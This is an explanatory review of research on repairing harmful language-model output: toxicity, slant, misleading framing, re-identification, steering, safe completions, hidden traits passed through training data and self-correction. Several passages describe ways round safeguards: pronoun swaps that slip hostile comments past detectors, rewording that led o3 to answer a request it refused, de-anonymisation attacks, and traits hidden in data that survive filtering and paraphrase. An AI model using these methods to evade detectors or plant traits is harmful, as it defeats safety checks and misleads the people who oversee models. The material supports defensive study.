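Language models are replacing older classifiers as detectors, but they tend to over-flag text that contains "you", so a bad repair that removes the word can look good. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared the judgements of Claude Haiku 5.5 with those of crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

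Yue and Vance then used a fixed rule to change second-person words to third-person ones. In comments that the crowd had called toxic, this lowered Haiku's flag rate from 74.0% to 65.1%. Haiku called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but not the version with "they", which still suggests brain damage. No rater had called the original toxic, though Haiku's first verdict was arguably the better one.

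A pronoun change can therefore get a hostile comment past a detector, but Haiku still flagged almost two-thirds of the toxic comments after the change. Some of those that passed may have become milder, since an insult to someone's face can hurt more than one about an absent person. Still, an editing program that tries many small changes and keeps whichever lowers the detector's score could learn to change pronouns.

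### Implicit hostility from ordinary prompts

GPT-3 wrote the toxic half of *ToxiGen* because researchers gave it hateful examples. Models also produce implicit toxicity when asked to continue ordinary web text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) measured this in Pythia-1B, a small model, with a classifier trained to recognise implicit hate. The score is the toxicity of the most toxic continuation for each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

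| Method | Implicit toxicity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.548 |
| Word filtering | 0.450 |
| Toxicity filtering | 0.404 |
| RAD | 0.286 |
| *IF-GUIDE* | 0.245 |

Filtering by words lowered the implicit toxicity score by 18%, and the two strongest methods, RAD and *IF-GUIDE*, lowered it by about half. RAD steers a model while it writes, and *IF-GUIDE* changes what the model learns in training, so neither edits finished text. But the comparison suggests that most of the implicit toxicity didn't depend on the words in the filter.

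Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They tested DExperts, another method of steering a model while it writes, on GPT-2. It produced safe text every time on ordinary prompts and 98.5% of the time on prompts from *ToxiGen*. But they measured safety with Perspective, the service that missed three-quarters of the hateful *ToxiGen* statements in the 2024 audit, so the 98.5% score is weak evidence that the implicit hate is gone.

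Models also change the slant of the text they are given. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) had four models summarise interviews and product reviews, and checked whether each summary was more positive, negative or neutral than its source. Most of the models changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%. These models are now old, and a change in framing isn't necessarily harmful, but a summary of Dana's year could end up slanted against her without anybody intending it.

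### One word at a time on Wikipedia

The best evidence on repairing slanted wording concerns human writing. Wikipedia requires its articles to be neutral, and its editors often explain a change by citing that rule. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2019) compiles about 180,000 sentences before and after such changes. In a sample of 500, 58% of the changes dealt with framing, such as replacing "pilfered from" with "based on" to describe a game's relation to another. Another 25% dealt with how believable a statement seemed, often through a presupposition, and 12% with assumptions about groups, such as that all programmers are men.

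One of their examples is the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician". "Exposed" presupposes that he is unprincipled. With "described" instead, the headline still reports that somebody called him unprincipled but doesn't endorse the claim.

They trained programs on the sentences in which an editor had changed or deleted a single word. Their more accurate program made exactly the editor's change in 46% of test sentences. Crowd workers picked the word that the editor had changed in only 54% of sentences, while the program's detector picked it in 76%.

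Even the Wikipedia editors' own single-word edits reduced perceived bias only modestly. On a scale from −2 to 2, raters put the edited sentences an average of 0.55 points towards "less biased" compared with the originals. An edit that fully neutralised an obviously slanted sentence should have scored closer to 2, though many of the originals may have been only slightly slanted.

Pryzant and colleagues also say that the single-word edits are probably among the simplest cases. Editors changed about four words per sentence in the full collection, which excluded any edit that affected more than one sentence, replaced more than half the words or added a reference. The collection therefore can't show how to repair an article that gives nine paragraphs to a politician's critics and one to his defenders, since an editor could neutralise every sentence without changing that balance. *Seeing Like an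 AI* (2024) tested newer language models on the same problem and included longer edits for this reason.

Neutral words can mislead too. When a user marked "massacre" for replacement in a sentence about a man responsible for the "Lapa massacre", the program changed the phrase to "Lapa incident". If soldiers killed unarmed people there, "incident" is the slanted word. Similarly, "exposed" is fair if there is proof. Pryzant and colleagues point out that a better system would check whether a presupposition is true before removing it.

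### Accurate stories that mislead

Wording matters less when the slant comes from the choice of story. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much such stories reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. This study, too, concerns human writing. It drew on experiments with 18,725 people, and MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how the estimate works:

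1. Participants saw headlines from 130 stories about the vaccine, and the researchers measured how each affected people's intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of harm was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for one's health.
2. With the help of crowd ratings and a language-processing program, the researchers predicted the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the vaccine's rollout.
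3. They multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of people who had viewed it.

Falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged did more harm per view than unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. The unflagged stories reached so many more people that their estimated total effect was 46 times as large. The most viewed was a mainstream newspaper's story about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, with 54.9 million views.

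The factor of 46 is for "unflagged" stories, meaning those that fact-checkers hadn't marked as false. Some of these came from unreliable sites, so the figure doesn't apply to accurate stories alone. The study also measured intentions to get vaccinated, not vaccinations, and predicted most of the effects instead of testing them. But the study still gives good reason to doubt that removing false claims removes most of the harm.

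Language models seem to respond similarly when they read misleading context. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models questions they could answer correctly unaided, along with a misleading passage. A false passage led them to the wrong answer it suggested 75% of the time. A true passage that didn't apply to the question did so 29% of the time, though one model that was especially easy to mislead accounts for a good part of the 29%.

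Correcting a number can leave the misleading story in place. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on Facebook posts that exaggerated how many people had been arrested for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some of the models dropped the inflated figure but still generated the claim that people had been arrested for arson. In another test, the researchers kept the count at 24 and varied the wording, and the misleading wording alone was enough to produce the claim. They studied training rather than editing, but a fact-correction editor that replaced the inflated figure with 24 and kept the surrounding wording could leave readers with the same story.

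### Repairing a text by adding to it

Some of this harm is easy to repair because the text lacks only one fact. An editor can follow "Two customers complained about Dana" with "Her colleagues averaged seven complaints each." That makes the text locally repairable at *k* = 6. The addition is longer than the original five-word sentence, but it leaves that sentence intact and turns a criticism into praise.

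Wikipedia's editors sometimes do the same. One sentence stated that a new downtown "will bring back" something the city had lost. An editor added a few words to say that its promoters hoped this would happen, so the sentence reported their opinion instead of making a prediction.

Adding context can even fix the tweet about majority-white places. If the sentence appeared in a model's answer about American suburbs, an editor could add that banks and the government had long kept Black families from buying homes there. "Not a coincidence" would then refer to discrimination instead of white superiority. This is a good repair for a model's answer, but in a person's post it would fail on preservation because it would reverse the writer's position.

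An added correction doesn't fix the *ToxiGen* sentence about people "bred" for sports and entertainment. Saying that many members of the group are doctors and judges contradicts the sentence's "not much else", but still leaves them described as livestock. Adding "This isn't true" produces a text that makes a claim and immediately denies it. An added correction doesn't fix a presupposition either. "Dana has stopped ignoring her emails, though she never ignored them" makes no sense, so an editor has to replace the words that carry the presupposition.

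An addition also has to be where readers will see it. The article about the doctor said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on Facebook probably saw only the headline. Putting "cause unknown" in the headline would have reached them. With language models, text below the headline can help. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that slanted Chinese headlines changed four model families' judgements of how misleading and how serious the news was. Giving the models the full article substantially reduced the effect on their judgements of seriousness.

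Fixing a misleading omission also requires identifying what is missing. *RCMN* (2026) found that models could often tell how readers would probably interpret a misleading message and what its writer wanted. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, especially when it did so by omission. A model may therefore detect that the sentence about Dana is unfair but fail to identify that it needs information about her colleagues.

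Adding corrections is awkward when many sentences in a text are slanted. An editor could repair Dana's summary to say that she was on time on Tuesday, as always, that she answers her emails, that she spent £500 on train tickets, as her job required, and that she had fewer complaints than her colleagues. Each sentence would then be fair, but a manager might wonder why the summary includes so many suspicions that turn out to be unfounded. Park's judges preferred a whole-sentence rewrite for 26 of 30 mildly offensive texts. A summary like this one probably needs a rewrite too, by someone who has Dana's record as well as the draft.

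## Harm in the whole text: usable instructions, identifying details and hidden traits

Every sentence in the summary of Dana's year was unfair in its own way, so an editor could work through them one by one. In other texts, each sentence is acceptable and only the combination is harmful. An anonymous health record, for example, may give a patient's sex, ZIP code and date of birth. Many people share each of these facts, but *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that the combination is unique for about 87% of Americans. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. There are about 58,000 possible combinations of sex and birth date (2 sexes × 365 days × 80 years). If the 10,000 residents of a ZIP code were spread randomly across them, about 84% would have a combination that no other resident shared.

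Harm belongs to a combination when a text made of spans *s*₁, …, *sₙ* meets this condition:

- *H*(*sᵢ*) ≤ *h* for every *i*, but *H*(*s*₁…*sₙ*) > *h*

An editor who checks the date of birth, sex and ZIP code separately finds nothing to mark. A local edit may still work, since deleting the date of birth leaves a sex and ZIP code that thousands of people share. Deleting the sex instead would hardly help, because about 71% of residents would still be the only person in their ZIP code with their birth date. An editor can distinguish these two edits only by checking the whole text, and the right check depends on what someone could do with the text.

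| Text | Possible harm | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | They help someone commit a crime | Does the text make the crime materially easier? |
| An account of a person | It gives away who the person is | Can someone with access to other sources work out who it is? |
| Training data for another model | It passes on an unwanted trait | Does a model trained on it behave differently from one trained on comparable data? |

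### Instructions that still work after an edit

If an answer explains how to commit a crime, replacing "weapon" with "device" makes it sound milder but leaves the instructions just as useful. Wording can also mislead a model about a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began "Tell me how to".

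Deleting a step is better, but the reader may be able to fill the gap. An experienced baker can guess the rising time if a bread recipe omits it, but a beginner may not be able to. The remaining harm depends on what the reader knows, which the editor usually can't find out. The reader can also tell from the gap what to look up next. Cutting enough steps to stop a knowledgeable reader may remove most of the answer.

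### Steering a model while it writes

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, change what happens inside the model instead of changing its words. With each word it processes, a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that help determine the next word. Their system uses these as follows:

1. It sorts the activations from thousands of answers into 800 recurring patterns, which the paper calls concepts.
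2. It labels a concept harmful if the concept appears disproportionately in harmful answers.
3. It pairs each harmful concept with the most similar harmless one.
4. While the model writes, it checks the activation at each step. If the activation matches a harmful concept, the system turns it in the direction that leads from that concept to its harmless partner.

For the second step, let *N* be the number of answers in which a concept appears, *H* the number of those that are harmful, and *r* the share of all answers that are harmful. The system calculates

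- *p* = (*H* + 10*r*) / (*N* + 10)

and labels the concept harmful if *p* is greater than *r*. If 20% of all answers are harmful and a concept appears in 30 answers, 18 of them harmful, *p* is (18 + 2)/40, or 0.5. The tens in the formula keep a concept that appears in only two or three answers from getting an extreme score.

Garg and colleagues tested the system on Qwen3-8B, a small model, with 1,725 requests. The model had originally given harmful answers to 284 of them, and the system made edits for 283 of those. A classifier judged 87% of the model's new answers to such requests harmful without the system and 31% with it. The system also made edits for 1,081 of the 1,441 requests the model had originally answered safely, but the refusal rate for those requests barely rose, from 24.8% to 25.4%. An older method that pushes every activation towards refusal eliminated the harmful answers,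 but it also made the model refuse 96.5% of the requests it had answered safely.

On average, the system edited activations at about 63% of the writing steps in the harmful cases and 11% in the safe ones. These figures count edits to activations, not changed words. An edit may leave the next word unchanged, or it may change that word and, as a result, everything after it. The 63% also doesn't measure how much of the text was harmful, because a concept only has to be more common in harmful answers to count as harmful. But the rate was about the same in each quarter of an answer, which is consistent with harm that runs through a whole text.

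Such a change is probably no longer an edit. Each adjustment is local inside the model, but there is no limit *k* on how far the resulting text can differ from what the model would otherwise have written. There is also no finished harmful draft to preserve. The result is more like a first answer from a slightly different model than a corrected draft.

The new answers may also be worse. Garg and colleagues warn that part of the fall in harmful answers could come from degraded text. They measured repetition on a scale where 1 means no three-word phrase occurs twice. At the strength they chose for Qwen, the average score for harmful requests was 0.51, just above their minimum of 0.5. An answer too repetitive to be useful passes a test for harm, much as an empty text does, but fails on preservation.

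The system keeps a record of its edits, but people can read only a small part of it. After training, another language model tried to name the concepts, and only 7.9% of the edits had an agreed name for both the old and the new concept. One of these edits replaces guides to cyberattacks with refusals to give information.

### Writing a more limited answer

A model can also learn to write a different answer from the start. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced training focused on when to refuse with what it calls safe completion, which focuses on what the answer contains. The model learns to choose between answering in full, giving general information without practical detail, and declining while explaining why and suggesting an alternative.

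During training, each answer receives a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the rules has a safety score of 0, so it earns 0 however helpful it is. A curt refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The reward therefore favors answers that help as much as the rules allow.

For crime, the rules depend on whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier to carry out, which they call "meaningful facilitation". Someone who asks how car thieves work may get a broad overview of well-known methods but no instructions. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others. The same text can therefore be acceptable in one conversation but not in another, so an editor can't judge an answer without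 seeing the conversation.

GPT-5's safe completion for the firework question could not have been produced by deleting parts of o3's answer, because most of it is new material. GPT-5 declined to give figures, referred the user to safety standards and licensed professionals, and offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer. It also offered a template for the calculation with the numbers left out. A professional with the manufacturer's data could fill them in, so even this answer relies on withholding information that some readers can supply more easily than others.

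Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two kinds of training in a pair of otherwise matched models. Human reviewers rated the answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal activity, and judged 90% safe after the new training and 87% after the old. They found the answer from the model with the new training more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the other model's answer more helpful in 30%. On questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in more than their safety training, so the training may not explain the whole gap.

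The study didn't test whether an editor could have cut the detailed answers down to safe ones. This should work when an answer begins with a general overview and then gives instructions, because deleting the instructions leaves something close to a safe completion. If the practical details run through every paragraph, writing a new answer is probably easier. In later research, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and suggesting constructive alternatives.

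### A person without a name

Removing a name may not hide who a text is about. Suppose a therapist asks a model for an anonymous case study and it writes, "Our client is a vet in a village of 400 people, won an Olympic medal in 2012 and has depression." A program that masks names and addresses would find nothing to mask, but anyone with a search engine could probably identify the client. An editor could change the sentence to "Our client works with animals in a rural area and has depression." This local edit keeps everything another therapist needs, but noticing which details identify the client is harder than changing them.

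Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAT-Bench* that European law treats data as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, directly or indirectly, so removing the name may not be enough. One British standard for health data requires every record to match at least five people. British regulators also recommend a "motivated intruder" test, which checks whether a determined outsider could identify someone, and they now advise considering what language models can do.

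Krčo and colleagues tested 12 anonymisation tools. They created fictional people from American census data and had a language model write texts that mentioned these people's details. After each tool had anonymised the texts, another language model tried to recover the details. The researchers counted a person as identified if the second model recovered either a direct identifier, such as an address, or a set of details that, by their estimate, fewer than five Americans would share.

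The risk of identification after anonymisation was 44% when the original texts gave identifying details in a standard form, and 69% when they gave them in an unusual or disguised form. Most tools failed to reduce the risk from details that a text only implied. The researchers deliberately chose people whose details made them easy to identify, so the risk for an average person would be lower.

Evaluations of de-identification tools usually measure the share of identifying details removed. A tool that removes nine out of ten scores 90% whether it misses the person's date of birth or their sex, although the date of birth tells an attacker far more. Likewise, living in Rhode Island narrows the search much more than living in California.

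### Masking compared with rewriting

Microsoft's Azure service, which masks the details it recognises, lowered the risk most but often removed harmless text as well. Tools based on language models generally kept more of the text for a given level of protection. They also handled unusual forms, Spanish and Chinese better, but needed more computing power. Some of the language models were also told to mask, so the results aren't a clean comparison between masking and rewriting.

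One of the tools rewrites the text in rounds. In each round, a language model guesses personal details from the text, and the tool rewords it to make those details harder to guess. This greatly reduced the risk when the tool had the exact list of details to protect, and reduced it less when the list was generic. Rewriting can hide a combination of details that masking would leave visible, but the tool still needs to be told what an attacker would look for.

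A new text can also carry private information. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who already knows three facts about someone, perhaps from social media. The attacker finds the anonymised record that best fits these facts and reads the rest of it. For example, someone who knows about a woman's hobbies and recent job loss might find her medical record and learn about her drug use.

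The researchers tried this on patient descriptions from medical exam questions. After Azure's tool removed the identifiers, 74% of the original information was still available to the attacker. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on the descriptions and had it write new ones. The attacker could still infer 48% of the original information from the new descriptions.

The 74% may overstate the harm, because a patient description contains mostly symptoms and test results, which a tool for removing identifiers is supposed to leave alone. This information becomes harmful only if the attacker can connect it to a person. Some of the 48% may also be facts that many patients share, such as chest pain. But the result shows that writing new text from private text doesn't make the information anonymous.

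Xin and colleagues also tried differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the new texts. It gave the strongest protection, but a model answered the exam questions less accurately with the resulting patient descriptions than with no description. Under the earlier definition, differential privacy gets below *h* by giving up *c*.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that such trouble is unavoidable when a program tries to remove private information from ordinary writing. Whether a sentence is private depends on who wrote it, who reads it and what they already know, so nobody can specify in advance which spans to delete, and a program may remove too little or almost everything. *AgentDoxx* adds that a text that is anonymous today may identify someone next year because of new information elsewhere.

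### Stopping a model from naming the details

Sometimes a model's output about a text reveals private information that the text doesn't state. In *Sanitize Your Responses*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked four models to infer personal attributes, such as age or location, from online comments. The comments were synthetic, so the correct answers were known. Without protection, the models were right 45% of the time. When GPT-4 first rewrote the comments to hide the attributes, this fell to 18%.

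The researchers then left the comments alone and repaired the models' answers during generation. A small program monitors each model's activations and interrupts when they indicate that the model is probably about to give private information. The system discards the last few words before the user sees them, adds an instruction to avoid the private information, and has the model continue from what the user has already seen. With this system, the models inferred the right attribute only 3% of the time. Their average score on a general conversation test was almost unchanged, at 7.04 out of 10 compared with 7.05 without it.

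The 3% and the 18% describe different kinds of protection. GPT-4 changed the comments, so anyone who later receives only the new version has fewer clues. The repair system left all the clues in place and stopped one model from stating what they imply. Someone with the same comments could still work that out by giving them to another model or reading them carefully. The repair system may therefore be enough for a chatbot that answers questions about private files, provided nobody else can see the files, but not for a text that somebody plans to publish.

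### Data that passes on a trait

A text can also be harmless to everyone who reads it and still have a bad effect on a model that learns from it. Companies often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits that the text doesn't mention, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

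1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by telling it that it loves a particular animal.
2. The teacher answers requests that have nothing to do with the trait.
3. The researchers train the student on those requests and answers.
4. They ask the student about the trait.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred owls continue lists of random numbers, and removed any answer that referred to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts that student models trained on the remaining answers named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher model that behaved badly in many ways also passed on this behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations. That filter was like a list of bad words, and it failed because the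 trait didn't depend on the numbers it removed.

Gisler and colleagues then tested paraphrasing, which is closer to how someone might rewrite a text to clean it up. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins, for example, and instructed it to faithfully restate 1,000 sentences about things like microscopes and software. Another model rejected any paraphrase that seemed to change the meaning. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without that preference.

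Next, the teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences that criticized them, including one that called them "vicious bullies". The student model's preference for dolphins was still 18 points higher than the comparison model's. An editor who reads such a text for its meaning will find only criticism of dolphins.

The effect was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, but for owls it was too uncertain to count. Gisler and colleagues didn't test whether harmful behaviour also spreads through paraphrases.

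### Why another answer from the same model may not help

If the problem were in the draft, discarding the draft would solve it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the source is the state of the model that writes the text. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in roughly the same direction whatever it is writing about. To measure this shift, they averaged over many requests *x*:

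- *v* = average of [activations for *x* with the cat instruction − activations for *x* with a neutral instruction]

When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The student did acquire it when they added the shift without the instruction. Training on the teacher's answers also produced a similar shift in the student.

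If the model's state hasn't changed, a regenerated answer can carry the same trace of a hidden trait as the original. If an instruction causes the trait, the operator can delete the instruction and then regenerate. If the model acquired the trait in training, the trait affects each new answer too, and the operator needs to get the answer from another source.

Using a different kind of model to write the data should help, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. It should help because the trait usually spreads only between copies of the same model. Blank and colleagues attribute this to the way models represent ideas, since the direction that stands for cats in one model may mean nothing in another. However, in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a leaning deliberately hidden in training data could survive even when a different model paraphrased every answer.

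Rewording the requests instead of the answers also gives mixed results. Gisler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this weakened the effect. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues tried it in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), but students still acquired the trait in many cases. They had more success when they changed the training to penalise the student for moving away from its original behaviour, strongly at first and then less and less. When students trained on maths solutions written by teachers with a favourite animal, this penalty cut the average rise in preference for that animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. The students' maths scores still improved by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 under normal training.

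Subliminal learning may be less of a danger in practice than the owl results suggest. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on giving the student the same opening instruction in training and in use. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the matching instruction and 13% with none, compared with 9% before training. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to transfer harmful behaviour instead of a favourite animal and couldn't do so reliably.

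Researchers found these limits in small open models. Cloud and colleagues and Gisler and colleagues both got strong effects from OpenAI's models, but they used a training service whose methods aren't public, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply to those models. Anyone who reuses model output for training therefore has to test models as well as read the text. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and checking that model for unwanted traits. Testing the student requires a comparison model, because Yanagisawa and colleagues found that preferences also drift when a student learns from a teacher with no special trait.

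## Why people and models who edit a draft keep its errors

Someone who edits a harmful draft works from its words and may keep more of it than they intend. An editor asked to make the summary of Dana's year fair will probably still cover punctuality, emails, train tickets and complaints, in that order, and so keep the draft's assumption that these are what matter about her year. The editor may check the £500 against her expense claims but never look up the large contract she won, because the draft doesn't mention it. Someone who wrote from her record might have started with the contract.

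Errors in an edited text don't prove that the draft caused them, because the editor might have made the same errors writing from scratch. A fair test compares the same editor's work with and without the draft. The editor should get the same number of attempts in each case, because a second attempt raises the chance of success.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer for problems, and answer again after seeing the review. The models got no new information. The last column shows a second version, in which the system compared each answer with an answer key and stopped once the answer was right.

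| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Accuracy fell in every row of the table when the model had no answer key, but it couldn't fall with one, because the key kept the model from replacing right answers. Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction using such a key, but a model isn't needed to find answers that are already known.

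These falls in accuracy are weak evidence that models keep their errors, because much of the loss came from changing right answers. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to correct a wrong one. The wording of the review instruction also mattered. On 200 maths problems, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88% with one instruction and to 91%, a loss of one problem, with another.

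Another of their tests gives better evidence of the effect of seeing earlier answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 read each other's answers and revised their own, producing nine answers per problem. They got 83.0% of the maths problems right, compared with 88.2% for a simple vote among nine independent answers.

A model that leaves an error alone may not know the right answer, or may know it and fail to use it. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. A model that corrects the user but not itself must have known better. Tsui measures the difference like this:

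- blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Tsui measures a model's "blind spot" as the percentage by which its correction rate drops when the errors are its own rather than a user's. A model that corrects 80% of users' errors and 20% of its own would have a blind spot of 75%. The average for 14 models was 64.5%. Tsui attributes this to training examples, which rarely show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake partway through an answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

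Newer models trained to reason at length before answering had a blind spot close to zero, and leading models now usually work this way. But that result came from planted errors, and models often make mistakes that they can't recognise. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which suggests that telling a model that somebody else wrote its draft would leave about nine in ten of its errors in place.

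### What a wrong draft does to the next attempt

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each model hard problems either alone or with a wrong draft solution, which they told it to check before writing its own. The table averages the results over four sets of competition maths problems, 60 in total.

| Model | Correct without a draft | Correct with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
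| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The wrong draft reduced GPT-OSS-20B's correct answers by two-thirds but had little effect on the two strongest models. This result may overstate how well the strong models resist wrong drafts, because the wrong solutions came from weaker, open models. GPT-5 might do worse with its own mistakes, which are probably harder for it to spot.

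Models that were told in the prompt that the draft solution was wrong and that they shouldn't copy it were still much less accurate on most of the tests than they were without a draft.

Cheng and colleagues studied why models keep a draft's errors using the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They represented each attempt as a tree showing the order of the operations, and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. The trees of new attempts were closer to the wrong draft's tree when the model had seen that draft than when it hadn't.

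An invented example shows how an editor can get stuck on a draft's error. The task is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, and the draft is 4 × 7 − 8 ÷ 8, which makes 27. No solution starts by multiplying 4 by 7. A local edit can still fix the draft, since adding one pair of brackets gives 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8) = 24, but to find it the editor has to give up the draft's first step.

One remedy is to plan before using the draft. Cheng and colleagues had models write a strategy for each problem from scratch, then keep only the parts of the draft that were correct and useful. On a set of science questions, all six models did better this way than when they revised the draft first. Qwen3-32B, for example, got 58% right with its own plan and 27% with a revised draft. It also got 58% right with no draft. On one set of maths problems, however, four of the six models did better with revised drafts.

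### Wrong turns in a conversation

In a long conversation, a model's earlier answers become drafts for its later ones. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete requests into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model given only this may answer that he needs three hours. If the user then adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the correct answer becomes five hours, because Jay gains only 12 an hour.

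Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average when they received a request one piece at a time than when they received it all at once. Lost information doesn't explain much of this drop, since models that received all the pieces together in a list kept about 95% of their performance with the complete request.

This drop has at least two possible causes, since the models got some facts late and their own premature answers stayed in the conversation. A further test with GPT-4o helps to separate them. The model scored 90.9% when it got the pieces as a list, 59.1% when it got them one by one, and 76.6% when it got them one by one and the user repeated them all at the end. With the repetition, it had the same facts as in the list, so the remaining gap of 14 points probably comes from what was already in the conversation, including its wrong answers.

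Performance didn't fall on a translation task in which each message added two sentences to translate. The translation of an early sentence can stay the same when later ones arrive, but learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. Earlier answers hurt performance most when new information requires changing them.

Researchers disagree about why models do worse over several messages. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to misunderstandings about what the user wants rather than a lack of ability. Training also seems to reduce the problem. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even leading models still have it, but they trained small models to perform 92% to 100% as well over several messages as on complete requests.

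### Repairing code compared with asking again

Programming is a convenient place to compare editing with starting again, because a computer can test each new program. In Verma's study of small code models, a model got up to eight more attempts at each task it failed. Some prompts included the failed program, along with either only a notice that it was wrong or the test result showing how it had failed.

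| Model size | Original request only | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

The two smaller models solved more tasks when they didn't see the failed program. For the largest model, the differences were too small to be meaningful. The test result made no measurable difference compared with the bare notice. Including solutions to other tasks in the prompt did no measurable harm, so the prompt's length doesn't explain why the smaller models solved fewer tasks when they saw the failed program.

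Given test results, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 12.2 points more tasks than on its first attempt, but it did even better when it was simply asked again. Without retries as a comparison, the gain would have looked like successful repair. Seeing a failed program also did less harm to models with better first attempts, which fits the small losses of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro when given wrong maths drafts.

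*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) found that repairing programs can solve more tasks than generating new ones, depending on the number of first drafts. When GPT-4 wrote 10 programs and repaired each failure once, it solved 5% more tasks than with 20 independent programs. When it wrote only 2 programs and made 10 repairs to each, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 independent programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of first drafts is more likely to include one close to a working program. Ten repairs to a bad draft may all keep the same bad approach.

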